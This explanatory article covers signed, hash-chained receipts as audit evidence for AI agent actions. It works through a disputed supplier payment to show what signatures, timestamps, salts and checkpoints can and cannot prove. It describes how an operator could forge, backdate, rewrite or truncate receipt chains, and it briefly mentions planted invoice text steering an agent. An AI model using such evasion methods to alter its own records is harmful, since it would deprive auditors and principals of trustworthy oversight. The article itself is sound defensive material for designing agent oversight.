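# Signed receipts as audit evidence for AI agent actions: what a third party can verify and what it cannot

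## What is a signed receipt, and who relies on it?

A signed receipt is a small digital record of a single action by an AI agent, such as paying an invoice or editing a file. An AI agent is a system that uses a language model to act through software tools. The receipt records the person or organisation the agent acted for, the limits on the agent, the action, the decision to allow or refuse it, and the result. A cryptographic signature covers these contents, so an outsider can check which key signed the record and whether anyone has altered it since. Receipts are intended for auditors, trading partners, regulators and courts, who have no particular reason to trust the company that runs the agent.

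Suppose a treasurer lets an AI agent, run by a software vendor, pay her company's suppliers. The agent may pay only suppliers on her list, up to €5,000 per payment and €12,000 per day, until 31 March. On 12 March 2026, it pays €4,800 to Brandt Tooling. In April, the treasurer wants the vendor to reimburse the payment because she says she removed Brandt from the list two days before it was made. The vendor checks its log and finds an entry for 12 March that reads "payee on list: yes".

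That line proves little, because the vendor wrote it, stores it, can edit it, and bears the loss if the entry should read "no". The bank's statement is independent of the vendor, but it shows only that €4,800 left the account, and the bank never saw the treasurer's list. Toraman (2026), in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, calls this a "first-party evidence problem" because the account of what happened comes from the party that ran the agent. Sahu (2026), in *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents*, calls a record that the operator can silently edit "evidence of intent, not evidence of fact". This is probably too strong, since an honest vendor's log may well be accurate and other documents may support it. But an outsider who has only the log has to trust the vendor.

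Suppose instead that the vendor's system had signed a record at the moment of payment, with a fingerprint of the supplier list it had just consulted, and had sent the treasurer a copy within a minute. The vendor could not then produce a different list in April without contradicting its own signature. This protection depends largely on the treasurer's early copy because, as Sahu concedes, whoever holds the signing key can rewrite a history and sign it again. A receipt that never leaves the vendor's disk is therefore only a modest improvement on the log.

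### The parties

| Party | Role | In the treasurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts | The treasurer, for her company |
| Agent | The AI system that acts through tools | The payments agent |
| Operator | Runs the agent and its infrastructure | The software vendor |
| Enforcement point | Checks each request against the rules, then lets it through, holds it or refuses it | The vendor's payment gateway |
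| Receiving service | The outside system that the agent calls | The bank |
| Issuer | The party whose key signs the receipt | The vendor, with a key kept in the gateway |
| Verifier | Anyone who checks a receipt without having to trust the party presenting it | The company's external auditor |

The vendor fills three of these roles, so the treasurer might still have doubts even if the signature is valid. The agent does not sign anything itself. Sahu expects the signer to be the enforcement point beside the agent, and Toraman similarly has the boundary that governs the agent issue the receipt.

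Toraman also separates the verifier from the relying party, who acts on the verifier's result and may never check the receipt themselves. The April dispute has several relying parties. The treasurer wants her money back from Brandt, who wants to keep it. The vendor wants to show that the agent kept within its limits, and a receipt the treasurer has held all along is better proof of that than anything the vendor could produce later. If the dispute grows, a regulator or a judge may also become a relying party.

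### Hashes, signatures and trust anchors

A hash is a short fingerprint of data. Toraman and Sahu both use SHA-256, a function that turns input of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same input always gives the same string, changing even a comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second input that matches. Sahu prints a sample record whose hash begins 18a2a79a, and anyone who copies the record exactly can recompute the full hash. An issuer can use a hash to commit to a document without disclosing it. The vendor puts the hash of the supplier list in the receipt, and if someone later produces a list, the auditor hashes it and compares the two hashes. Sahu and Toraman also put a hash of the previous receipt into each new one, which links the receipts into a hash chain.

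Hashing hides a value only if the value is hard to guess. For example, there are 500,000 possible amounts from one cent to €5,000, and a laptop can hash them all in about a second to find the match. Toraman therefore permits a keyed hash, which mixes in a secret that the issuer keeps. However, an outsider without the secret cannot check a keyed hash.

A public-key signature depends on two numbers that a computer generates together. The owner keeps the private key secret and shares the public key. The owner uses the private key to compute a signature from the record. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that record and that key, but cannot use the public key to produce a new signature. Signing leaves the record readable. Toraman and Sahu both chose Ed25519, a widely used scheme with 64-byte signatures. In Sahu's demonstration with two linked records, changing the user's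 name from "alice" to "mallory" in the first record causes a verifier to report a bad signature on that record and a broken link at the second.

All this connects a record to a key but does not show that the key belongs to the vendor. Anyone can generate a pair of keys, write "payment gateway" into a record and sign it. Sahu's format includes the public key in the receipt, so a forger who encloses his own key passes every internal check. The verifier therefore needs a trust anchor, a public key that she obtained independently and accepts as the vendor's. The auditor might take it from the service contract that both companies signed in January, but she should not take it from the file of receipts that the vendor sends in April. Sahu requires the key to come through a channel independent of the log, while Toraman assumes that the verifier already holds a set of trusted keys and does not say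 how she came to trust them.

### The receipt for the Brandt payment

In readable form, the receipt might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Receipt | No. 212, with the hash of no. 211 |
| Principal | The treasurer, for her company |
| Authority | Listed suppliers only; up to €5,000 a payment and €12,000 a day; until 31 March 2026; hash of the supplier list in use |
| Action | Pay €4,800 to Brandt Tooling, invoice 3391 |
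| Decision | Allowed; €6,900 already paid that day |
| Result | Bank accepted the payment order |
| Time | 12 March 2026, 14:05:31 UTC |
| Issuer | The vendor's payment gateway, with its key identifier and signature |

Neither Toraman's format nor Sahu's has exactly these fields. The table names the treasurer, but a Toraman receipt identifies the principal only by class, as HUMAN, SERVICE, POLICY or SANDBOX_SIM (a simulated run). It records the decision and the result in a single field with seven permitted values, such as ALLOWED, BLOCKED and EXECUTED. Sahu's receipt records success as yes or no and has an open field for details. It can also name the agent and user, but the signer fills in those names and nobody else confirms them.

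The receipt would probably not show the payee or the amount in plain text either. Toraman forbids issuers to put raw prompts, tool arguments or secrets in a receipt, and Sahu advises them to record identifiers and hashes instead of contents, since receipts last for years and are shared with outsiders. The auditor would then need to get the payment details from the treasurer or the vendor, hash them, and compare the result with the hash in the receipt. She would also need to know how the vendor arranged the details before hashing them, because Toraman does not specify an arrangement, so two honest issuers can compute different hashes for the same payment.

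### Validity and sufficiency

A receipt is valid if it passes its cryptographic and format checks. Whether it is sufficient depends on what someone wants to know. A valid receipt for the Brandt payment is sufficient for an auditor who asks whether the holder of the gateway's key recorded the payment as allowed, but not for Brandt's bookkeeper, who wants to know whether the money arrived. Toraman requires validity and sufficiency to be separate results. In Toraman's example, a receipt marked EXECUTED may be valid, but a verifier must not accept it as the authorisation for the action, because only a receipt marked ALLOWED can serve as one.

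Toraman keeps the claim this narrow on the grounds that an overstated record is worse than none, since the people relying on it cannot tell where its support ends. For example, an auditor who sees the word "valid" beside receipt 212 might take it as the answer to whatever question she had in mind. Toraman describes an "evidence verifier" that would judge whether the evidence is sufficient to answer a stated question, but no program can yet claim to conform to that role, because the proposal does not define the approval records, outcome records and trust settings it would need. For now, a program can report whether a receipt is valid under Toraman's rules, but a person has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

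These are the questions that an outsider may put to the receipt:

| Question | For the Brandt payment | Who is likely to press it |
|---|---|---|
| Who signed? | Did the vendor's gateway issue this receipt, or did someone else with a key of their own? | The auditor |
| Is anything missing? | Did the agent make other payments on 12 March that have no receipt in the file? Anything above €300 would break the daily limit. | The auditor |
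| Who authorised it? | Had the treasurer granted these limits, and was Brandt still on her list? | The treasurer, a court |
| Did it happen? | Did €4,800 reach Brandt's account? | Brandt |
| Why? | What led the agent to pay this invoice on this day? | The treasurer, a regulator |
| Was it wise? | Would a careful payer have held the invoice back and asked about it? | The treasurer, an insurer |
| Was it free? | Did the agent settle on the payment itself, or did text that someone had planted in the invoice steer it? | A security investigator, a court |

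### Proposals and standards

There are many overlapping proposals for signed receipts. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, lets individuals post proposals as Internet-Drafts, working documents that lapse after six months unless their authors renew them. Toraman's and Sahu's formats are both Internet-Drafts of August 2026. Sahu lists seven related drafts on agent records, in versions dated from 29 March to 15 August 2026, and admits that chaining, Ed25519 signatures and offline checking are now common. The drafts differ more in what they record and when. In Nelson's *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (2026), the user signs the agent's scope and time window before the agent starts. Mih's *Agent Action Capsules* (2026) calls for a record of every refusal, error and timeout as well as every completed action. According to Help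 Net Security's *Asqav*, João André Gomes Marques has released an open-source Python library of the same name that signs each agent action and chains it to the one before. Toraman and Mih both build on SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust), a general architecture that Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues set out in June 2026 in RFC 9943, *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. Under SCITT, an issuer signs a statement, and a separate service enters it in an append-only log and returns a proof of registration. This proof is also called a "receipt", but it is a different object from the agent's action receipt and has a different issuer.

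RFC 9943 is a Proposed Standard, but it prescribes no format for agent actions, and no standards body appears to have adopted one. When the SCITT working group met in Vienna on 24 July 2026, its chairs noted "a flurry of interest in new streams of work". The session slides (IETF, 2026) list three options for the group: finish and wind down, write a new charter, or keep an informative registry of formats for other groups to use. At the same meeting, Mih asked the group to adopt only a neutral rule for turning any record into bytes and an identifier, and to leave the meaning of agent records to a future group called AUDIT, which has no date. Kühlewind (2026) had requested an IETF session to form that group in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, aiming for common audit records for questions such as who initiated an action and under which authority. The IETF had declined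 the request on 6 July. A related proposal, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), reached a second version on 7 September but is still an individual draft, as is Toraman's.

Outside the IETF, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a final draft on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. Sahu reads it as giving a model of what to log but no interoperable record format with protection against tampering. A company that wants receipts written into a contract this year is therefore choosing among proposals. The contract should name the version as well as the format, because some receipts that a lenient verifier would have accepted under Toraman's first version are rejected under the second.

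## What does a valid signature prove?

Sahu's format is simple enough to build a receipt by hand. Each receipt is a line of JSON, a common text format that pairs field names with values. For the Brandt payment, the vendor's gateway might fill in the fields like this:

| Field | Meaning | Receipt 212 | Signed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| step_id | Identifier of this action | 212 | Yes |
| action_id | Kind of action | bank.pay | Yes |
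| params | Details of the action | Amount, invoice, payee | Yes |
| success | Whether the action succeeded | true | Yes |
| ts_ms | Milliseconds since the start of 1970 | 1773324331000 | Yes |
| actor (optional) | Names of the agent and user | payments-agent, treasurer | Yes |
| prev_hash (absent from the first receipt) | Hash of the previous receipt | 64 characters | Yes |
| public_key | The signer's public key | 64 characters | No |
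| signature | The signature itself | 128 characters | No |

A signature applies to a sequence of bytes, so the signer and the verifier must agree on exactly which bytes stand for these values. Sahu puts the seven signed fields in the order of the table, with no spaces between them. Inside params, the signer sorts the fields by name. Inside actor, the agent comes before the user. If a receipt has no actor, the signer leaves out the field name as well as the value. For receipt 212, the bytes are these, with line breaks added to fit the page and the previous hash shortened:

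```
{"step_id":"212","action_id":"bank.pay",
"params":{"amount_cents":480000,"invoice":"3391","payee":"Brandt Tooling"},
"success":true,"ts_ms":1773324331000,
"actor":{"agent":"payments-agent","user":"treasurer"},"prev_hash":"5e0c..."}
```

The gateway then signs the bytes with Ed25519, which does its arithmetic with points on a fixed curve. There is a rule for adding two points, and everyone starts from the same point B. The private key gives the gateway a secret number s. The public key is the point A = sB, which means B added to itself s times. Computing A from s is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to get from A back to s. To sign a message M, the gateway takes four steps:

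1. It hashes M together with a second secret from the private key, which gives a number r.
2. It computes the point R = rB.
3. It hashes R, A and M together, which gives a number k.
4. It computes S = r + ks and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed prime.

The signature is R followed by S, each 32 bytes long. The auditor has A, R, S and M, so she can recompute k and check that SB = R + kA. This holds for an honest signature because SB = (r + ks)B = rB + k(sB).

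If M changes by even one character, k changes and the equation fails. Sahu's published test replaces a whole name, but changing one digit is enough. The time in the first sample receipt is 1755300000000, and changing its last digit to 1 moves the time by a millisecond and makes the signature invalid. Only someone who knows s can compute a new S that is valid for the changed M.

Because r depends only on the key and the message, signing the same bytes twice gives the same signature. The signature therefore doesn't show when the vendor made it. If the vendor signs the bytes of receipt 212 in March and again in April, the two signatures are identical.

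### Checking one receipt

To check receipt 212 on its own, the auditor's program does the following:

1. It reads the line as JSON.
2. It checks that the required fields are there, with the right types, and that the key and signature have the right length.
3. It rebuilds the signed bytes from the values.
4. It checks the signature against the public key in the receipt.
5. It compares that public key with the trust anchor.

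Sahu's full procedure also compares each receipt with the one before it. None of this needs a network connection or help from the vendor. The program must report a malformed line instead of skipping it, because someone may have inserted it into the file.

The auditor does need a program she trusts. Sahu lists four existing verifiers, one of which is a web page that checks the receipts embedded in it. If the vendor sends her that page, the vendor has also supplied the code that displays the word "valid".

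The auditor should also know which fields the signature covers. Sahu allows extra fields in a receipt and tells verifiers to ignore any they do not recognise. Someone could add "approved_by": "CFO" to receipt 212, and the signature would still pass. An auditor who sees the whole record beside a green tick could easily assume that the gateway had signed the approval too. She could detect the addition from the hash in the next receipt, but only if she has that receipt. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) seems safer because it has the issuer sign everything in the body of the receipt, including fields that a verifier does not know.

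### Same data, different bytes

Verification programs written in good faith are most likely to go wrong when they rebuild the signed bytes. The same data can be written in many ways in JSON, since 4800, 4800.00 and 4.8e3 are the same number and an object's fields can come in any order. In Sahu's first sample receipt, the details arrive in the order rule_id, tier, class, but the signer sorted them alphabetically before signing. A program that checks the signature against the record exactly as it arrived will reject a valid receipt.

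Sahu keeps the outer fields in a fixed order because deployed software already signs that way. Farley uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a published set of rules that sorts every field. A program that follows one set of rules cannot check signatures made under the other. Even sorting by name is ambiguous because emoji and some rarer characters sort differently depending on how a program stores text. Programs also print fractions differently. Sahu advises issuers to avoid non-English characters in field names and to write quantities as whole numbers, which is why receipt 212 records 480000 cents.

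In version 01 of the draft, Farley told issuers in one passage to sign a hash of the bytes and in others to sign the bytes themselves. A reader, Sam Gardner, noticed the contradiction, and Farley corrected it in version 02. Michael Msebenzi then built an independent verifier and found another contradiction about what the signature covered. Two careful programmers could have followed either version and failed to verify each other's receipts. Version 03 still allows two layouts with different signing rules, and a program that applies the wrong rule will reject correct receipts.

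The problem is much older than AI agents. *Digital signatures have a big problem with meaning* (Wheeler, 2005) quotes Peter Gutmann's view that programs get such encoding rules wrong so often that the only safe method is to copy the original bit for bit. Sahu does this for the links between receipts, hashing each line exactly as sent, but not for the signature.

A failed check may therefore mean that someone altered the receipt or only that two programs processed it differently, and the auditor should rule out the second explanation before she accuses anyone. A false pass would be worse, and it could happen because JSON readers differ in which value they keep when a field name appears twice. If someone adds a second "success" field to receipt 212, the verifier might check the original value while the auditor's screen shows the new one.

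### Whose key is it?

Step 4 uses the key inside the receipt, which a forger can supply, so an auditor needs step 5 to catch a forgery. For example, the draft prints the private key for Sahu's samples, the byte 01 repeated 32 times, so that programmers can test their software. Anyone who has read the draft can use that key to sign a receipt for any payment, and the receipt will pass steps 1 to 4. It will fail step 5 because no auditor has that key on file as the vendor's.

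Farley forbids verifiers to accept a key contained in a receipt unless an independent source confirms it. Without that confirmation, Farley considers the signature "strictly worse than no signature at all", because it gives false assurance. Farley added this rule in version 02, after a public test of version 01 exposed the gap. Acceptable sources include a key file at a web address that demonstrably belongs to the issuer, and a key that the verifier's own organisation has configured. A verifier should also report which source it used.

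Farley ranks the web address above the configured key, but the treasurer should probably reverse that order. She is in dispute with the vendor, which controls its own website. The vendor could publish a new key in April and deny that the old one was ever its own. That denial would be much harder if the old key were printed in the contract that both companies signed in January.

### What the signature leaves open

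If all five steps pass, the auditor can conclude that someone who could use the gateway's private key signed these bytes. People often assume a signature proves more than this.

The signed statement may be false. If the gateway had loaded an outdated supplier list, it would have recorded Brandt as a listed supplier, and the signature would still be valid. Similarly, `"success": true` shows only that the gateway recorded a success.

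The person named in a receipt may never have held the key that signed it. Receipt 212 names the treasurer as the user, but she signed nothing. Sahu calls such names "attribution, not authentication". Several of the vendor's engineers may also be able to access the gateway's key, and the signature looks the same whoever uses it.

The stated time may also be wrong, because it comes from the gateway's clock or someone typed it in. The first sample in Sahu's draft of August 2026 is dated 23:20 UTC on 15 August 2025, and its signature is valid even if it was made at some other time.

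Someone may also reuse a genuine receipt. A copy of receipt 212 verifies just as the original does, so someone could present it next week as permission for a new payment. Farley suggests rejecting receipts more than 24 hours old when they are offered as proof of current permission. That rule would make no sense in an audit, where almost every receipt is older. Sahu also concedes that the signed bytes do not begin with a label for the protocol, so a signature made for one purpose could pass for one made for another. The vendor can reduce this risk by using the gateway's key only for receipts.

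Maurer (2003), in *Intrinsic Limitations of Digital Signatures and How to Cope with Them*, argues that a digital signature is a string of bits with no link to any real-world event, and that nobody can determine when, where, how or by whom it was created. Yet people who use digital signatures risk being held liable for one they never agreed to, which might result from a break-in, a misleading screen, a flaw in the cryptography, or a mistake by whoever certified the key. They may not know what their computer signed, whereas people who sign on paper normally know whether they signed and what they signed, so they can meaningfully deny a forgery. Wheeler similarly objected to digital signatures "supposedly acquiring attributes of human signatures".

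Maurer proposed that users sign the document together with a recording of a conscious act, such as their own voice agreeing to it. This might help when the treasurer sets the agent's limits, although voice cloning has made such recordings much easier to fake than they were in 2003. The proposal doesn't help with receipt 212, because the gateway signs it automatically with nobody present. The vendor's staff may not know the receipt exists until the treasurer complains.

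### Trusted timestamps

A timestamp can show that a signature existed by a certain time, though Maurer thought that even a timestamp could not tie the signature to an event. The usual protocol is RFC 3161, *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain et al., 2001), which was designed for signatures in general. It has been a Proposed Standard since 2001 and has had one formal update, RFC 5816.

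The gateway hashes its signature and sends the hash to a timestamp authority, an outside service with a reliable clock. The authority returns a token with the hash, the time and a serial number, signed with a key it uses for nothing else. It receives only the hash, so it learns nothing about the payment, and the token does not identify the requester. The auditor later hashes the signature on receipt 212 and compares the result with the hash in the token. She also checks the token's signature using the authority's public key, which she must get from a source she trusts.

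A token from 14:06:00 on 12 March shows that the signature existed by then. The receipt's stated time is 14:05:31, so the vendor could have backdated it by at most 29 seconds. If the token were from 3 April, the vendor could have backdated the receipt by about three weeks. Adams and colleagues therefore recommend getting a token within minutes or hours of signing.

The token does not show the earliest time the receipt could have been signed, so the vendor might have signed it in February. The receipt could rule this out only if it included something that nobody could have known in February, such as a random number that the auditor published on the morning of 12 March.

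Timestamps also have limited accuracy. If two tokens are each accurate to within one second, their times must differ by more than two seconds for the auditor to tell which came first, unless the authority guarantees the order of its tokens. This does not matter if the treasurer removed Brandt two days before the payment, but it would if she had done so only one second before.

A thief could also steal the authority's own key and create backdated tokens, so nobody could trust any token under that key, including genuine ones from before the theft. Adams and colleagues suggest that the authority keep a record of every token it issues, or that users get tokens from two authorities. They also advise users to timestamp old tokens again from time to time, because no key stays secure forever. This matters for receipts that companies keep for years. A large enough quantum computer could work out an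 Ed25519 private key from the public key, so Farley recommends a newer signature scheme, ML-DSA-65, for new deployments.

### Stolen keys and backdating

Suppose a thief copies the gateway's private key on 20 March. The vendor finds out and revokes the key at 09:00 on 2 April, telling verifiers to stop accepting it. On 5 April, the thief signs a receipt for an invented payment and backdates the receipt to 12 March.

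Sahu admits that the format has no way to detect this. Farley treats every receipt signed with a key that has been stolen as suspect, which protects the auditor but casts doubt on receipt 212 as well as the forgery. If she instead accepted every receipt dated before 2 April, she would accept the forgery too.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes a way to separate them. In his protocol, Sello, receipts go into a public log that accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. The log records when each entry arrived. If the signer's key has been revoked, Sello rejects any receipt that reached the log at or after the time of revocation, whatever date the receipt itself gives. In Sello the receiving service signs the receipts, but the rule would work equally well for the gateway's key:

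| Receipt | Stated time | Log's time | Judged by stated time | Judged by log's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine (no. 212) | 12 March | 12 March | Accepted | Accepted |
| Forged on 25 March | 12 March | 25 March | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly accepted |
| Forged on 5 April | 12 March | 5 April | Wrongly accepted | Rejected |
| Genuine, but logged late | 2 April, 08:59 | 2 April, 09:01 | Accepted | Wrongly rejected |

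Figuera acknowledges the gap in the second row, where a thief can forge receipts until the vendor revokes the stolen key. Verifiers may also rely on a copy of the revocation list that is up to 24 hours old, so the thief may gain up to another day. The last row is a side effect of his advice that services answer the agent first and send the receipt to the log in the background.

The vendor could close the gap by backdating the revocation to 20 March, but this would also invalidate every genuine receipt signed since then. The option to backdate would also tempt a vendor that regretted receipt 212 to claim that the theft had happened on 11 March. Adams and colleagues allow for a rule that gives signers a fixed period to report a stolen key, and a signature is not certain to stand until that period ends. If the contract set the period at 30 days, the vendor would have until 11 April to disown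 receipt 212.

Figuera believes nobody had used a log's time this way before, in transparency logs or for agent receipts. The principle dates back to at least 2001, when Adams and colleagues told verifiers to compare the date of revocation with an outside timestamp. Figuera gets the outside time from the log, so a signer who already publishes receipts there does not need a separate authority to provide it.

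### Hashes instead of content

Receipt 212, as written above, shows the payee and the amount to anyone who reads it. The gateway would probably record hashes of them instead, since Farley, like Toraman, forbids issuers to include the agent's inputs to a tool. But Farley allows a receipt to include a preview of the input's first 256 characters with its hash, and a short payment order would fit entirely within that preview.

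A plain hash of the amount would not hide it, since there are only 500,000 possible amounts to try. Equal amounts also have equal hashes, so a rival supplier with several receipts can see which payments were equal without guessing.

Hashing several fields together helps less than one might expect. If there are 40 suppliers and 10,000 possible invoice numbers, the rival has 200 billion combinations to try. Trying them all would take more than two days at a million hashes per second, but only 20 seconds on a graphics card that computes ten billion per second.

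The standard solution is a salt, a string of random bytes that the issuer adds to the value before hashing it. Farley requires a separate salt of at least 16 bytes for each field. There are 2^128 possible 16-byte salts, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and the same graphics card would need around 10^21 years to try them all. To prove the amount, the vendor gives the auditor the amount and the salt, and she repeats the hash. The vendor cannot substitute a different amount afterwards, because it would have to find a second combination of amount and salt with the same hash.

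Revealing a salt exposes only one field, which is an advantage over the keyed hashes that Toraman allows. If the vendor uses one secret key for many receipts and reveals it to prove a single amount, the auditor can then guess the amounts in all the others.

By contrast, Figuera's Sello receipts contain plain hashes of the agent's input and the service's output, but the service encrypts them so that only the agent's owner can read them. An outsider therefore has no hash to test guesses against.

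### Showing one field and hiding the rest

Separate salts make selective disclosure possible, which means proving one field to someone without revealing the others. Brandt's bookkeeper may want proof that receipt 212 is for invoice 3391, while the vendor wants to keep the supplier list private. Farley handles this with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. With four fields in alphabetical order (amount, invoice, list and payee), the issuer does the following:

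1. It hashes each field's name, salt and value together, which gives four hashes: a, i, l and p.
2. It hashes a and i together to get x, and l and p together to get y.
3. It hashes x and y together to get the root, which goes into the signed receipt.

To prove the invoice number, the vendor sends the bookkeeper the number, its salt, and the hashes a and y. The bookkeeper computes i, then x, then the root, and compares the root with the one in the receipt. The salts prevent the bookkeeper from finding the fields behind a and y by guessing. Because each hash includes the field's name, the vendor cannot present the invoice number as an amount.

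Programs must also use the same rules to build the tree. In a tree with five fields, the proof for the last field needs one hash under Farley's rules, but three in a program that pads the tree to eight places. Farley notes that SD-JWT, an existing standard for selective disclosure, uses a plain list of salted hashes instead, and recommends it for data in that standard's token format when a tree isn't needed. For a receipt with four fields, the tree saves only about 100 bytes, so a list is probably simpler.

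Selective disclosure also lets the vendor hide information that counts against it. It could prove the payee and the invoice number while withholding a field that shows Brandt was not on the list. Farley warns that recipients of a receipt listing the evidence behind a decision should not assume they have seen all of it. Farley also defers tying a disclosure to one recipient until a later version, so for now the bookkeeper could pass the proof to anyone.

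### When the content is gone

The auditor can use a hash to check a document she has, but not to recover a missing one. The supplier list is the document that matters in the April dispute, and receipt 212 contains only its hash. If the treasurer kept both versions of the list, the auditor can hash each one, using the salt if there was one, and compare the results with the hash in the receipt. A match with the older version would show that the gateway recorded a list that still included Brandt, and the dispute would then be over whether the treasurer's change had reached the vendor. A match with the newer version would mean that the gateway allowed a payment to a supplier missing from the list it recorded.

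If neither version matches, the auditor can't tell whether the gateway used some other list or someone saved the same list with different line endings. Farley tries to prevent this ambiguity for the rules that a gateway applies. The issuer hashes each file of rules separately, hashes the list of file names and file hashes, and publishes the files so that anyone can repeat the calculation. Hashing the files separately matters because a file containing "ab" followed by one containing "c" would otherwise give the same hash as "a" followed by "bc".

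If nobody kept the list, the hash is almost useless. The auditor cannot tell whether the gateway computed it from a real list or just wrote 64 random characters.

Deleting a salt has a similar effect. Without it, the treasurer cannot show that the hash in receipt 212 stands for €4,800, even if she has a bank statement for that amount. A company may want this when it has to erase personal data, because it can destroy the values and their salts and leave the signed receipts alone. If the hashes were unsalted, anyone could recover a deleted amount by trying all 500,000 possibilities. Farley seems to have such erasure in mind, since Farley requires issuers who derive salts from a secret for each person to ensure that erasing one person's secret does not affect anyone else's records.

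But a vendor that wants to hide a mistake can delete a salt too, and the signature on the receipt will remain valid. The treasurer should ask for the payment details and the salts along with her copy of each receipt. With Sello, she would also have to look after her own decryption key. Figuera has no recovery procedure for a lost key, so if she lost hers, she could never read her past receipts again.

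## Can a verifier tell that records are missing?

The auditor is satisfied with the signature on receipt 212 and now asks whether the agent paid anyone else on 12 March, since more than another €300 would break the daily limit. The vendor sends her a file of receipts, and every one of them is valid. A payment could still be missing from the file in four ways:

| Gap | What happened | What could reveal it |
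|---|---|---|
| Deleted from the middle | Someone removed a receipt that has others after it | The next receipt, which contains the missing one's hash |
| Cut from the end | Someone removed the latest receipts | A note of the chain's length that the vendor does not control |
| Withheld from a search | A log holds the receipt, but a search did not return it | A full copy of the log, or a second log |
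| Never recorded | The agent acted and nobody made a receipt | Nothing in the receipts themselves |

### A chain of five receipts

Suppose a fault in the gateway's running total let through two more payments that afternoon. The complete chain then ends with these five receipts:

| Receipt | Payment | Total for the day | Contains the hash of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 210 | €2,400 | €2,400 | 209 |
| 211 | €4,500 | €6,900 | 210 |
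| 212 | €4,800 to Brandt | €11,700 | 211 |
| 213 | €1,000 | €12,700 | 212 |
| 214 | €600 | €13,300 | 213 |

If someone deletes receipt 212, receipt 213 comes directly after 211. Receipt 213 still contains the hash of 212, which does not match the hash of 211, so the auditor's program reports a break at 213. Writing the hash of 211 into receipt 213 would not hide the deletion, because the signature on 213 covers that field and would then fail.

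Deleting the last two receipts leaves a file that ends at 212, with every link intact and a permissible daily total of €11,700. Sahu acknowledges that the loss can't be detected from the remaining records, and that this is true of any chain without external support. This is probably the more serious weakness in practice, because people tend to stop an agent soon after something goes wrong, so the receipts they most need are near the end.

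The vendor can also repair a break in the middle, because it holds the gateway's key. It deletes receipt 212, writes the hash of 211 into 213, and signs 213 again. That changes the hash of 213, so the vendor has to update and sign 214 too, and then every later receipt. After it renumbers the receipts and corrects the totals, the shorter chain passes every check. Figuera measured about 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt on a laptop, including encryption, so signing 100,000 receipts again would take less than a minute.

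Brian Kuan's Halo-record, an open-source Python package, writes an agent's actions to a hash-chained file that anyone can check without a key. But as Help Net Security's *Halo-record* explains, an operator can delete a day's records and rebuild the hashes, leaving the file consistent.

Sahu rejects the claim that a chained log shows everything the agent did, but accepts the claim that the log "has not been altered since it was written". The second claim holds only if nobody with the key rewrote the log and nobody cut off its end.

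The treasurer could rule out both if she had her own copy of receipt 214. It contains the hash of 213, which contains the hash of 212, and so on, so changing or removing any earlier receipt would also change 214. Her copy would be enough to show that something had changed, but she would need copies of the other receipts to find out what.

### Six ways a chain can fail

Toraman also numbers the receipts in a chain, starting from 0. Sahu's format has no such number, so a verifier cannot distinguish a missing receipt from a repeated position. With the numbers, Toraman's verifier checks a set of receipts for six failures:

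| Failure | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|
| chain-link-broken | A receipt does not contain the hash of the one before, or the first receipt contains a previous hash |
| chain-sequence-duplicate | Two receipts have the same number |
| chain-sequence-gap | A number is missing, or the numbers do not start at 0 |
| chain-scope-mismatch | The receipts name more than one chain |
| chain-tenant-split | One chain names two different customers |
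| chain-key-discontinuity | Receipts from one agent name different signing keys |

Each receipt may be valid on its own even when the chain has one of these failures. The verifier must report every failure it finds, because different failures call for different responses. A broken link suggests that someone altered the file, while two receipts with the same number might mean that the vendor signed two histories or sent one receipt twice. Toraman fails the chain in either case, but asks the verifier to note when the two receipts are identical.

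Toraman's format does not support checking part of a chain, so an auditor who only cares about March still has to start from receipt 0. The vendor also has to start a new chain whenever it changes the gateway's key. Sahu advises one chain per signer, since two programs writing to the same chain would create a fork. A vendor with several gateways, or several keys over the years, will therefore have several chains. Even if one chain passes all six checks, the vendor may have withheld others, so the auditor needs a list of the chains from another source.

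The checks also do not fully prevent someone from adding receipts to another party's chain. If a second trusted company signs a receipt in the name of the vendor's agent, the verifier detects the change of key. If the company invents a new agent name, none of the six checks fails, because Toraman has no rule about which agents may write to a chain.

### Checkpoints

A checkpoint is a signed statement of how long a chain is and what its latest hash is. Suppose the gateway signs one at 18:00 on 12 March, with 214 as the latest receipt, and sends it to the treasurer. The auditor can compare it with the file that the vendor produces in April. Toraman's verifier reports one of three results on whether the end of the chain is missing:

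| Checkpoint | File ends at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Names 214, valid | 214 | Answered: they agree |
| Names 214, valid | 212 | Answered: they conflict |
| Names 212, valid | 214 | Answered: they agree, because the chain has grown since |
| None | 212 | Unanswered |
| Names 214, signed with an unknown key | 212 | Unusable, so the question remains unanswered |

For the third row, the hash in the checkpoint must also match receipt 212 in the file.

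A conflict does not show who is at fault. The vendor may have deleted receipts, signed two histories or made an error in the checkpoint, and Toraman forbids the verifier to choose between these explanations. A checkpoint that the verifier cannot authenticate must not count against the chain, because otherwise anyone could accuse the vendor of deleting records by making up a checkpoint. Existing software does not yet follow these rules. Toraman admits that the reference implementation gives the same verdict for a conflict and for a chain that has only grown, so an honest vendor could come under suspicion.

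The vendor could also choose an old checkpoint that matches the shortened file. If the gateway signed one at 14:06, just after the Brandt payment, it would list 212 as the latest receipt. It would never expire, because Toraman sets no age limit. The auditor should therefore get the latest checkpoint from someone other than the vendor. Kuan's solution for Halo-record is a witness outside the operator's control that stores the number of records and the latest hash at regular intervals. He plans to fund his work by running such a service, so he has a financial interest in the argument, but it seems right.

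The time between checkpoints also affects whether a verifier can detect a deletion. If the gateway issues a checkpoint every hour, the vendor could delete a receipt from 14:10 before the 15:00 checkpoint, which would then match the history without that receipt. Toraman leaves the interval to each deployment.

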